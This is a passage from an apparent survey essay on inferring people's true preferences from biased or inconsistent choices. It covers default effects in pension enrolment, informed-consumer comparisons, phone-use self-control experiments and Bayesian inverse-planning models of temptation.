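A model of how people make errors can imply that someone's true preference is the opposite of the one they express every time. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who ranks four options as *c*, *b*, *a*, *d* on one occasion and *d*, *b*, *a*, *c* on another. She puts *b* above *a* both times, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule does too. But suppose that whenever she reverses two options that are far apart in her true ranking, she also reverses everything between them. Then only two true rankings fit, *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* and *d*, *a*,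 *b*, *c*, and both put *a* above *b*. One of her reports reverses *c* and *d*, so it must also reverse *a* and *b*, which lie between them. The other report's only error is to reverse *a* and *b*. The example is artificial, but it shows that unanimous choices are safe evidence only under some accounts of how people make errors.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, give a case in which assuming that a man has made an error lets us infer his preference. He sees a coin land heads six times in a row, then asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he asks for the opposite. If he believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely (the gambler's fallacy), he is assigning blueberries to the result he expects, so he prefers blueberries. If he just likes betting on a change, we can't tell from his choices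 which berry he prefers.

They would also fit a man who expects runs to continue and prefers huckleberries, a mirror image like those in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. But an analyst can learn more by offering him money instead of fruit. If he bets on tails after six heads, and we assume he wants to win, he probably believes the fallacy. Kőszegi and Rabin defend their explanation partly by arguing that the same fallacy explains behaviour elsewhere.

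*Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes a growing body of research that models both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to choose unwisely. Those forces can include false beliefs, but also preferences that the researcher judges irrelevant to welfare, so the models still contain a normative assumption.

### Searching for the correction that restores consistency

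An analyst may not know which bias is affecting a person's choices. Seror (2024), in *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, proposes trying different corrections and keeping the one that makes the choices most consistent.

This requires a measure of inconsistency. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2 one week, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on four apples and two loaves. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so she seems to prefer the first basket in the first week and the second basket in the second. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as clearly turned down only when it cost less than 80% of what she spent. Her inconsistency is therefore 20% on one standard index, due to Afriat.

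Seror treats each purchase as a distorted version of the one an unbiased shopper would have made. He selects a type of distortion, such as inattention (adjusting too little from a simple default) or salience (overreacting to whatever stands out). He then searches for the strength at which undoing the distortion leaves the fewest or smallest contradictions among a person's choices. In data from a portfolio experiment and from supermarket scanners, correcting for one or the other of these biases accounted for more than 99% of every person's contradictions.

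A correction could achieve this simply by making contradictions impossible. To check, Seror compared how often random choices would contradict each other in the original and corrected data, and found little difference. In the original data from the portfolio experiment, women and older people appeared more averse to risk. After the correction, estimated risk aversion fell and its links with sex and age became much weaker.

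As with the corrected health utilities, the corrected choices may be consistent without being what people want, because two different corrections might remove the same contradictions but imply different preferences.

### Counting the people who ignore the default

All these methods need several choices from the same person. But an employer or a website usually sees each person choose only once, under one default. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what we can infer about a group's preferences from such data.

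Suppose 80% of people choose A when A is the default, and 30% choose A when B is the default. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The default does not affect which option a person prefers.
- The people who face each default are alike on average, as they would be if a lottery had assigned them.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
- Defaults only pull people towards themselves, so nobody picks an option just because it is not the default.

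When B is the default, 30% choose A. By the last assumption, they would also choose A if it were the default. When A is the default, 20% choose B, and by the same assumption they would choose B either way. Because the two groups are alike, these shares apply to everyone: 30% always choose A, 20% always choose B, and the remaining 50% follow the default. Nobody can tell whether a particular person who accepted a default is a follower or would have chosen that option anyway.

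Those who choose the same way regardless are the consistent choosers. If *s* is the share choosing A when A is the default and *r* the share choosing A when B is, the proportion of consistent choosers who prefer A is

r / (r + 1 − s) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 60%.

Simply averaging the two results would give 55%, because the followers split evenly between the options and pull the average towards half.

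The followers' choices don't show what they prefer. The share of the whole population that prefers A could therefore be anywhere from 30%, if no followers prefer it, to 80%, if they all do. Someone who believes that followers have no real preference can settle for the 60% found among non-followers, because there are no other preferences to estimate.

The fourth assumption matters a great deal. Suppose 10% of people are contrarians who always reject the default. They are counted in both the 30% who chose A against the default and the 20% who chose B against it. Removing them leaves 20% who always choose A and 10% who always choose B, so two-thirds of consistent choosers prefer A. If 20% are contrarians, the most possible given these data, all consistent choosers prefer A, but they are only a tenth of the population. So without the fourth assumption, at least 60% of consistent choosers prefer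 A, while the share of the whole population that prefers A could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

### What would narrow the range

To get from a range to a single figure, an analyst needs to know how people's preferences are related to their tendency to follow defaults. If the two are unrelated, followers prefer A at the same rate as everyone else, so 60% of the whole population prefers it. If people who prefer A are less likely to be followers, at most 60% of followers prefer it, and the range for the whole population is 30% to 60%. If they are more likely to be followers, the range is 60% to 80%.

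There are good reasons to expect people's preferences to be related to their susceptibility to defaults. Rejecting a default takes effort, so people may bother only when they have a lot to gain. If most people who prefer A feel strongly and most who prefer B don't, those who prefer B will be more likely to accept whichever option is the default. Education could also affect both what people want and how carefully they read forms. An analyst who can observe the relevant characteristics can compare people who follow the default with people of the same age or income who choose the same option regardless of the default, assuming that preferences and susceptibility are unrelated within each group.

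She can also change how easy it is to resist the default. Suppose a shorter form raises the share choosing A against the default from 30% to 35%, and the share choosing B against it from 20% to 35%. The share who follow the default then falls from 50% to 30%. Of the 20% who start choosing for themselves, 5 points choose A and 15 choose B, so a quarter of them prefer A. The possible share of all people who prefer A narrows to between 35% and 65%. This works only if the form does not change what people prefer or make anyone more susceptible to the default. The comparison also doesn't show whether the remaining followers resemble those who stopped following.

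### What employees wanted from a pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied the method to 9,887 employees of an American health care and insurance company, using data from Madrian and Shea (2001). Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the pension plan, and 49.1% did. After that, the company enrolled new employees unless they opted out, and 85.9% stayed in. So 49.1% would enrol under either default, 14.1% would stay out under either, and 36.8% would follow the default. Of the 63.2% who are consistent, 77.7% prefer to enrol.

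| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some employees may be contrarians | 35.0% to 100% |
| Defaults only attract | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Also, employees who prefer to enrol are no more likely to be followers | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Also, preferences and susceptibility are unrelated among employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| Instead, employees reject the default only when enough is at stake | 69.2% |

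Enrolment rose under the new policy in every group of employees that Goldin and Reck examined, so the assumption that defaults only attract passed the one test available. They also had evidence for the third row. In groups where more employees chose consistently, a larger share of those consistent choosers tended to prefer enrolling. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, after adjusting for age, race and sex.

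The two single estimates are fairly close, but the first implies that 70.9% of followers prefer to enrol, while the second implies that only 56.1% do. The second figure is lower because, under that estimate, the employees who don't bother to reject a default are those with little to gain either way. Both estimates suggest that automatic enrolment gives most followers the option they prefer, although the second suggests that getting that option matters less to them.

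The method's weakest point is its assumption that consistent choosers prefer what they choose. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that the method removes only the effect of the default. It treats an employee who is too impatient to save under either policy as preferring not to save. Such impatience could explain why most consistent choosers under 30 who earned less than $20,000 seemed to prefer staying out.

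Goldin and Reck offer a more rational explanation. The company added 50 cents to each dollar that employees saved, up to 6% of their pay, but employees kept the match only if they stayed for two years. Members of groups with a low preference for enrolment did tend to leave sooner, and the relationship was very close. Many young, low-paid workers therefore plausibly had good reason not to enrol. The pattern does not rule out impatience, because the groups that leave jobs quickly may also be those that find it hardest to save.

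## Market choice: comparing people with their better-informed counterparts

To detect a mistake that people make under every default, such as being too impatient to save, economists need a situation in which people don't make it. Some researchers tell a random group of buyers about a cost they may have overlooked. Others compare ordinary shoppers with experts, or compare what someone does with what she chose in advance. They then estimate how much the mistake changes what people will pay, and treat that amount as the size of the mistake.

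### Putting a price on a mistake

Suppose a shop sells two printers, one of which uses much less ink but prints more slowly and costs $20 more. A shopper who hasn't thought about ink would pay up to $12 extra for it, so she buys the other one. If she knew what ink costs, she would pay up to $27 extra. Her bias is $15, but the mistake costs her only $7, because she misses something worth $27 to her that she could have had for $20.

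A second shopper minds the slowness more. He would pay $2 extra for the economical printer before learning about the ink and $17 extra afterwards. His bias is also $15, but it costs him nothing, because he is right to refuse that printer whether or not he knows about the ink.

Let v be the extra value of the economical printer to an informed shopper, b the amount by which a shopper's bias makes her undervalue it, and p the difference in price. She buys the economical printer if v − b > p, but she would be better off buying it if v > p. A subsidy equal to b lowers the price difference to p − b and makes the two conditions identical. With a $15 subsidy, the economical printer costs $5 extra, so the first shopper buys it and the second doesn't, just as they would at full price if they were informed. A ban on the other printer would also help the first shopper, but the second would have to pay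 $20 more for a printer worth only $17 more to him.

In practice, people's biases differ. Someone who understands ink costs and would pay $10 extra for the economical printer has no bias, yet the subsidy would lead him to buy it even though it costs $20 more to supply. The best subsidy therefore equals the average bias of the people who are on the point of switching, as Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) show in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*.

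### Information that might persuade

Allcott and Taubinsky applied this reasoning to compact fluorescent light bulbs, which use about a quarter as much electricity as incandescent bulbs and last about eight times as long. In 2010, Americans had put them in only 28% of the sockets that could take them. People might have disliked the bulbs or overlooked the savings.

The experiment used a nationally representative online panel of 1,533 people. Most of them chose between one fluorescent bulb and four incandescent ones at 15 pairs of prices, read two screens of information, and then made the same 15 choices again. Each participant had $10 to spend and received what they had chosen in one randomly selected decision. The treatment group learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with fluorescent ones. The control group read about other topics, such as trends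 in bulb sales.

Learning about the costs raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2.30 on average. When both packages cost the same, 77% of the people who had learned about the costs chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that the best subsidy would be about $3, and that banning incandescent bulbs would cost consumers 44 cents per package sold.

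A ban mainly harms people who chose incandescent bulbs at every price, even when those cost $10 and the fluorescent bulb was free. These buyers account for 4% of purchases. Allcott and Taubinsky assume, based on what such people said, that these buyers value the incandescent bulbs at $15 more than the fluorescent one. If the figure were only $10, the lowest that fits their choices, a ban would still cost roughly 20 cents per package.

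All these figures depend on the information being a "pure nudge", which corrects mistakes and has no other effect. But people who have just been taught and quizzed on the savings might choose the bulb because they think the researchers want them to. Allcott and Taubinsky therefore also told some of the treatment group that the bulb contains mercury and takes time to warm up. These participants' willingness to pay rose by $2.14, compared with $2.49 for those who learned only about the savings. The difference was not statistically significant, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of more than a dollar. Participants also had very different ideas about the purpose of the study, which makes it less likely that they were all trying to please the researchers in the same way.

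A second experiment put customers under more social pressure but had less effect. Research assistants who introduced themselves as from Harvard surveyed 1,087 customers in four large home improvement stores, and discussed energy costs for about three minutes with a random half of them. Among customers who went on to buy a relevant bulb, the discussion raised the fluorescent share by 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An extra 20% discount raised it by about 10 points. The discussion may have had little effect because shoppers had already read the store's displays about energy use, or because they forgot the information when faced with hundreds of packages.

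Shoppers could still have been biased despite the store result, because information changes market share only when it moves someone's valuation past the price. The second printer buyer's valuation, for example, could rise by $15 without changing what he bought. In the online experiment, Allcott and Taubinsky estimated the bias near market prices at $2.11. When they instead measured it by the price cut that would have had the same effect on market share as the information, as many earlier studies had done, they got only $0.94.

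A bigger worry is that the online lesson corrected too little. It described a saving of $40 but raised people's willingness to pay by only $2.30. Only about 30% of the treatment group could state the correct saving afterwards, and their willingness to pay rose by about a third more than average. Some participants may have expected to break or discard the bulb early, which would make a small increase reasonable. Others may undervalue savings that arrive a few cents at a time, even when they know the total. When Allcott and Taubinsky assumed that this undervaluing explained why so many informed people were nearly indifferent between the bulbs, the best subsidy rose to $8 and the ban became beneficial. The case against a ban therefore depends on assuming that any reluctance left after the lesson reflects taste rather than bias.

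#### Taxes that shoppers know about but overlook

American shops usually add sales tax at the till, so shoppers may know about the tax but not think about it when choosing products. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) studied this at a grocery store that displayed tags with tax-inclusive prices on 750 products for three weeks. Demand for those products fell by 8%.

To see how this measures inattention, suppose a price rise as large as the tax would cut demand by 12%. If revealing the tax cuts demand by 8%, the tax must already have reduced demand by the other 4 points, so shoppers were responding to a third of it. Allcott and Taubinsky report that Chetty and colleagues' actual estimate was 35%.

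The tags could also have put people off by making them think the store had raised its prices. Chetty and colleagues have other evidence that does not involve tags. When American states raised excise taxes on alcohol, which are included in the displayed price, people cut their drinking significantly more than when states raised sales taxes. They estimated from this that drinkers gave sales tax only 6% as much attention as the displayed price. The two figures are too far apart for either to be a general measure of how much attention people give to tax, but both suggest that people give less attention to sales tax than to the displayed price.

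Ignoring the tax may still be a sensible heuristic. Suppose a shopper sees a hairbrush for $7, forgets 50 cents of tax and buys it although it is worth only $7.20 to her. She loses 30 cents but avoids having to calculate the tax. An analyst who assumed she had accounted for the tax would wrongly infer that the brush was worth at least $7.50 to her, but it would be odd to conclude that she shops badly. Chetty and colleagues propose a model in which shoppers lose little by ignoring some taxes, even though the taxes have large effects on government revenue and social welfare.

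### Experts and ordinary shoppers

Researchers can avoid the risk of pressuring people by studying those who are already well informed. This is the "informed preferences" approach on Beshears and colleagues' list. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) applied it to products such as aspirin. At the time, the pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same active ingredient and dose.

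The data came from American households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases between 2004 and 2011, and from surveys about occupation and product knowledge. The main comparison of occupations covered 279,499 purchases of headache remedies by 39,555 households. National brands made up 26% of the average household's purchases but only 9% of pharmacists'. Pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the store brand than people outside health care who had similar incomes and family circumstances and shopped at the same chain, in the same area and quarter.

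A researcher could measure this bias in dollars by comparing the most that informed shoppers and other shoppers would pay extra for the brand. If pharmacists would pay at most 50 cents extra for Bayer and another shopper would pay up to $5, her bias is $4.50. At the CVS prices, she pays $4.30 extra for something worth 50 cents, so she loses $3.80. Using a fuller model, Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everyone chose as pharmacists and physicians do, consumers would gain 4% of what they spend on headache remedies, or about $115 million a year.

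This inference requires pharmacists to have the same underlying tastes as everyone else. They might simply care less about brands, or get free samples at work. Several checks count against these explanations:

- Lawyers, who are also highly educated and well paid, bought fewer store-brand remedies than physicians, pharmacists or nurses.
- Among people who were not currently employed, those whose last job was as a pharmacist or physician were still 14 points more likely to choose the store brand.
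- Health care workers chose much the same active ingredients and forms of pill as other people.
- Pharmacists and physicians were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda, so they do not seem to be thriftier in general.

Chefs were 12 percentage points more likely than similar shoppers to buy store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda, which fits the idea that expertise matters. But they were also 11 percentage points more likely to buy store-brand headache remedies. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that chefs apply some of their knowledge to other products. Chefs may also care less about brands in general, in which case the comparison overstates ordinary shoppers' mistakes about sugar.

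Another check was limited to people who could name the active ingredients in all five leading brands and firmly believed that store brands were just as safe. In this group, the gap between pharmacists or physicians and people outside health care fell to 3 points and was not statistically significant. This suggests that the difference comes from what people know and believe, not from their profession. However, people who firmly believe that store brands are just as safe have little reason to pay for a national brand, whatever the source of that belief.

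Even if pharmacists share other people's tastes, they may get less out of a branded painkiller. In some studies, branded painkillers had a stronger placebo effect. If believing in Bayer gives a shopper extra relief worth $5, she gains 70 cents by paying the $4.30 premium, and a pharmacist who talked her out of that belief would leave her worse off. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes this possibility. Harsanyi's informed preference has a similar difficulty, because learning the facts would change how well the pill works for her.

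One advantage of this method is that it doesn't assume brands are worthless. Across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. If experts are willing to pay for most of these brands, ordinary shoppers who do the same are probably not making much of a mistake. Assuming that brands are worthless would instead count as waste the full $44 billion a year that Americans would have saved by always buying the store brand when there was one.

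### Paying to restrain oneself

Someone who spends longer on her phone than she intended may already know all the relevant facts, so an expert may not be the right comparison. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, compared people's phone use with the use they would choose in advance. In their model, a person planning ahead values x hours of use at u(x), but when the time comes she acts as if they were worth u(x) + γx. The temptation γ (gamma) is an extra pull, measured in dollars per hour, much like the smoker's craving.

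The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random group could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most of the group could not override them immediately. Limits were optional, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Having the option reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the option for three weeks.

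Another random group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. If use falls in proportion to payment and the limits remove all temptation, the 22-minute reduction from the limits implies that temptation is worth about 22/56 × $2.50, or $1 an hour. This rough calculation leaves out habit. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

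Using the apps less today makes it easier to use them less tomorrow, so removing temptation permanently should reduce use by more than 22 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues estimate a reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31%. The increase from 22 to 48 minutes depends on their model of habits, including an assumption about how quickly habits fade. The effect also varies widely between people. In a policy brief on the same experiment, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that temptation adds less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

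Wanting a limit is good evidence of a self-control problem only if people understand what they are asking for. Carrera and colleagues (2021) found that people may sign up for commitments because they are confused or want to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the limits for 12 weeks, long after any confusion should have passed, and that those who used them more also reported more signs of addiction.

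They also asked people to compare the payments for reducing use with a fixed sum equal to what they expected to earn from them. Someone without a self-control problem should prefer the fixed sum, because she could collect it without giving up phone time she enjoys. But 24% valued the payments more highly and said they wanted the incentive.

Participants with neither limits nor payments underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, so they evidently knew that they would exceed their ideal. Better forecasts would remove little of the conflict between what they plan and what they do.

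### Does the planner have the final say?

Treating temptation as an error assumes that a person knows what she wants better when she sets a limit than when she reaches it. This is not obvious. When she decides in the morning to limit herself to 30 minutes of videos, she doesn't know that a friend will send good news in the evening, and she may have forgotten how much she enjoys the videos. Her willingness to pay for the limit shows that she wants to control her later self, but not that she is right to. Her later self might pay just as much to remove the limit. Bernheim and Rangel raised the same problem about the smoker.

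One reply is that the planner learns from experience. Participants could loosen the next day's limits at any time, and anyone who noticed they kept missing things they valued had 12 weeks to do so. Only about 4% of the group opted out of the limits permanently. This reply addresses the worry about ignorance better than the worry about authority, because loosening tomorrow's limit is still a choice made in advance.

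Another reply is to ask people afterwards, when they are neither planning nor tempted. Both the limits and the payments reduced reports of losing sleep and using the phone for longer than intended. The payments also raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant, and neither treatment clearly improved happiness or satisfaction with life. The 2026 brief reports similarly small gains from experiments in which people gave up Facebook for four weeks, or Facebook or Instagram for an additional five. Looking back, people therefore agree with the plan to use their phones less, but their answers don't suggest that temptation had been seriously harming their lives.

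Someone can use an app too much and still be much better off for having it. The same brief estimates that overuse costs the average participant $4.62 over three weeks. It also cites estimates that each social media platform gives Americans benefits worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

A more direct test may come from the design of the limits. When participants reached a limit, some could extend it immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, someone who asks for more time in 20 minutes is less swayed by it, but still knows how her evening is going. If she still wants the extension, that is some evidence that the limit was wrong. Allcott and colleagues are analysing these differences with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer. The comparison will need careful interpretation, because some people may give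 up on an extension just because waiting is a nuisance.

Even a planner with perfect self-control chooses only for herself. A 2025 study by Bursztyn and colleagues found that social media appears to benefit users when each person's use is valued separately, but that the total is negative once harm to non-users is included. Some users would prefer that a platform did not exist, but stay because leaving alone would mean missing out. Such a user may set no limit on her use and pay to keep her account, and neither choice would show that she wishes everyone would leave.

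## Computational models that infer tastes and biases together

The economists who measured the pull of social media could offer people time limits and payments. An analyst who can only watch what a person does has to infer both the pull and the person's preferences from the same actions. One way to try this is inverse planning, in which the analyst writes a program that simulates how a person with given preferences and beliefs would act, then searches for the preferences and beliefs that make the person's observed actions likely.

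Most of these simulated people are noisily rational. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) simulated people who can also hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. They did this partly because of cases like our smoker's, in which a model could correctly predict that someone will smoke every day and still be wrong about what she values.

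### A walk past the donut shop

Their main example is a woman looking for somewhere to eat on a small map. She takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe but eats at a donut shop she passes on the way. That choice suggests that she prefers donuts, even though she didn't go to another branch of the same chain that was slightly nearer to where she started.

Evans and colleagues explain her walk by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for only

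1 / (1 + *kd*)

of its full value. The number *k* measures how strongly she discounts, and if it is zero she doesn't discount at all. Suppose *k* is 1 and each step is a day. Then $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so she would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100. She would never change her mind like this if each day's delay cut a reward's value by the same percentage, because the ratio between the two sums would stay the same.

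We can ignore the nearer branch for now and suppose that *k* is 1, the donut is worth 10 to her, and the cafe is worth 16.

| Where she is | Donut | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the donut and 5 from the cafe | 10/4 = 2.5 | 16/6 = 2.67 |
| One step later | 10/3 = 3.33 | 16/5 = 3.2 |
| At the donut shop, 2 steps from the cafe | 10 | 16/3 = 5.33 |

She sets out for the cafe, but after one step she would rather have the donut. The same road leads to both places, so an observer sees nothing unusual until she turns in at the donut shop.

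She is a naive agent, so she expects to value things later as she does now. A sophisticated agent discounts in the same way but predicts her own change of mind. Suppose a sophisticated agent can avoid the donut shop by a detour that puts the cafe 7 steps away. If the cafe is worth 22 to her, the detour is worth 22/8 = 2.75, which is more than the 2.5 she would get from heading for a donut, so she takes the detour. If the cafe is worth 16, the detour is worth 2, and she goes straight for the donut because she knows she would end up there anyway. If the cafe is worth more than 30, she can walk past the shop safely, since even at the door the cafe is worth more to her than the donut's 10.

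### Working backwards from the route

To infer preferences, the program considers a large number of possible people. Each has a utility for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a discount rate *k*, a level of random error, and a type: naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all. For each possible person, the program calculates how likely she was to take the observed route. It then applies Bayes' rule:

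P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total for all possible people makes the probabilities add to one. P(person) is the prior, the probability the analyst gives to that kind of person before seeing the route. Evans and colleagues treated all values within a fixed range as equally likely.

A small example shows why it helps to know the route. Suppose an analyst thinks the woman is equally likely to be a naive agent who prefers the cafe or a non-discounter who prefers donuts. The naive agent stops at the farther donut shop 60% of the time and otherwise reaches the cafe. The non-discounter goes to the nearer donut shop 80% of the time and to the farther one 10% of the time. If the analyst knows only that she ate a donut, the probability that she prefers the cafe is 60/(60 + 90), or 40%. If he also knows that she walked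 to the farther shop, it is 60/(60 + 10), or 86%.

The route also limits how much she can like the cafe. With the numbers in the table and no random error, a naive agent sets out for the cafe and then stops for a donut only if the cafe is worth between 15 and 30. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in their program's output. If the woman was naive, she valued the cafe more than the donut, but not much more, unless she made very large random errors.

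False beliefs can also explain a choice. The sophisticated agent's detour passes a noodle shop, so if the shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The program gives this explanation weight only if she was likely to believe the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her route is equally likely however much she likes noodles, so it isn't evidence about her taste for them.

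In one example, the program was given three walks by the same agent, two ending at a donut shop and one at a cafe. It inferred a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A model that assumes she is time-consistent infers that she prefers donuts, and must treat her trip to the cafe as a random error. A probability of 0.59 is not much above even, however, and it depends on the prior. It rises if the analyst starts out believing that large random errors are unlikely.

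The program also treats her undiscounted utilities, 16 and 10, as her preferences, and discounting as a bias. Someone who gives more weight to choices made in the moment could accept every number in the output and still conclude that she prefers the donut. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that watching more walks would not show which interpretation is right.

### How people explain the same walks

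The woman on the map was fictional, so Evans and colleagues couldn't ask her what she wanted. They asked people to explain her behaviour instead, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw two walks suggesting that the agent preferred the cafe, followed by either the naive or the sophisticated route. They then rated four explanations. For the naive route, they rated temptation by the donut shop highest, ahead of a wish for variety, a preference for donuts and the distance to the cafe. For the sophisticated route, they favoured the explanation that the agent was avoiding temptation. Because participants had already seen evidence that the agent liked the cafe, the experiment mainly tested whether they would think of temptation as the reason for a departure from that preference.

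In the second experiment, 71 people saw a single walk with no background information and wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds of explanation were the three that the program ranked highest, with false beliefs and ordinary preferences ahead of temptation. One participant wrote that the agent "did not know there was a closer location" for donuts. The program ranks temptation lower because that explanation requires the cafe's value to fall within a narrow range, like the 15 to 30 above, and most possible people's values fall outside it.

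The third experiment is the weakest. Fifty people saw the three walks and judged which restaurant the agent preferred, and 54% said the cafe. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the program's 0.59, but their margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. If each person gave one yes-or-no answer, 27 people chose the cafe and 23 did not, and the usual formula gives a margin of about 14 points.

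Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that the program makes some of the same assumptions as ordinary people when they explain behaviour. That is useful because the program needs a source for its assumptions, but it does not show that the explanations are true. A vegetarian cafe and a donut shop suggest an explanation involving willpower before the agent has even moved, and people might have been slower to mention temptation if the agent had stopped at a bookshop. Human judges can also be less accurate than the person they are judging, as the observers were in Morris and colleagues' study of renters. Evans and colleagues call for testing such programs against other standards.

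### Candy, electric shocks and other people's tastes

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) provides better evidence on how people infer preferences. In the study, 85 students received cards showing 47 choices that someone else had supposedly made between bags of candy, or between sets of electric shocks. They ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular candy, or a tolerance for one particular shock.

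Someone who takes candy X instead of A, B, C or D probably likes X. But if she takes a bag containing X, A, B and C over a bag containing only D, she may just want more candy. Jern and colleagues modelled these judgements by applying Bayes' rule to noisy rationality, with a bag's value equal to the sum of the values of its candies. In their simplified illustration, each candy has a 40% chance of being worth 2 and is otherwise worth 1. Seeing someone choose X over A raises the probability that X is worth 2 from 40% to 51%, and seeing her choose it over both A and B raises it to 56%. If every bag contains X, the probability stays at 40%.

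The inverse decision-making model's ranking of the cards had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for candy and 0.90 for shocks, although the researchers did not fit it to the students' answers. They compared it with a feature-based model, which used up to ten features of each choice, such as the number of candies the person passed up. When the feature-based model was tested on cards left out of its fitting, its average correlations were 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, and a version less prone to overfitting reached 0.85 and 0.88. Among individual students judging shocks, a single feature described 21 of 39 better than inverse decision-making did.

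A second experiment, with 160 online participants, included a case where two rules of thumb conflict. Lee takes a bag with candies X and A, passing up two other bags of two candies each. Rachel takes a bag with only X, passing up two other bags of one candy each. Lee gave up more candies, which suggests that he likes X more, but only X could have attracted Rachel to her bag. Participants thought that Rachel liked X more, as the model predicts.

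In a third experiment, 30 people judged that making the same choice repeatedly is stronger evidence of a preference than making it once. They would have no reason to think so if they expected others always to pick the best option, because the first choice would then be enough to predict the second. People seem to start reasoning this way early. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, found that a simple economic model of choice matched young children's inferences about what other people like.

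When a scene contains no sign of a bias, people reason much like an economist using the noisy rationality formula, so they should be as likely as the economist to mistake the smoker's craving for a taste.

### Biases that follow from limited minds

Evans and colleagues put discounting into their simulated people by hand. Another approach is to assume that people do the best they can with limited memory, attention and computation, and see which biases result. Researchers call this computational rationality or resource rationality.

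De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, apply this approach to a well-known effect of irrelevant options. Suppose 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a London trip without coffee then raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. Noisy rationality can't produce this rise, because a new option adds a term to the denominator of the choice formula, so the share of every existing option has to fall.

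In this model, which comes from earlier work by Howes and colleagues, a person has only a rough sense of what each trip is worth to her. She compares the trips feature by feature and occasionally makes mistakes. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, which gives her some evidence that London with coffee is a good trip. She has no such evidence about Paris, so she raises her estimate of London with coffee, although her underlying preferences have not changed.

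De Peuter and colleagues tested two versions of this model on four sets of human choices, which were between hotels, cars with alternative fuels, rental properties, and voting districts. For the districts, people picked the one that looked more compact. The first version is the cognitive model itself, and the second also learns from the data how one feature affects the weight of another. They compared both versions with other models, including noisy rationality and a model that learns all its context effects from data. The scores below measure errors in predicting choices held back from fitting, so lower is better.

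| Choices | Noisy rationality | Learned context effects | Cognitive model | Cognitive model plus learned effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined model was significantly better than its rivals on three of the four. On cars, the model that learned all its context effects did best, which De Peuter and colleagues attribute to having too few examples of cars for training. The cognitive models had their clearest advantage when data were scarce. In a simulation using 75 participants' recorded choices between properties, they predicted the remaining choices better than the other models after each of the first 25 questions.

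A separate test with the voting districts is more interesting, because a model can predict choices better without capturing better what people want. Other participants had ranked six sets of districts, and the researchers compared these rankings with the utilities they had inferred from choices between pairs. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, noisy rationality scored 0.162 and the cognitive model 0.622. This means that noisy rationality put about 58% of pairs in the same order as the participants did, and the cognitive model about 81%.

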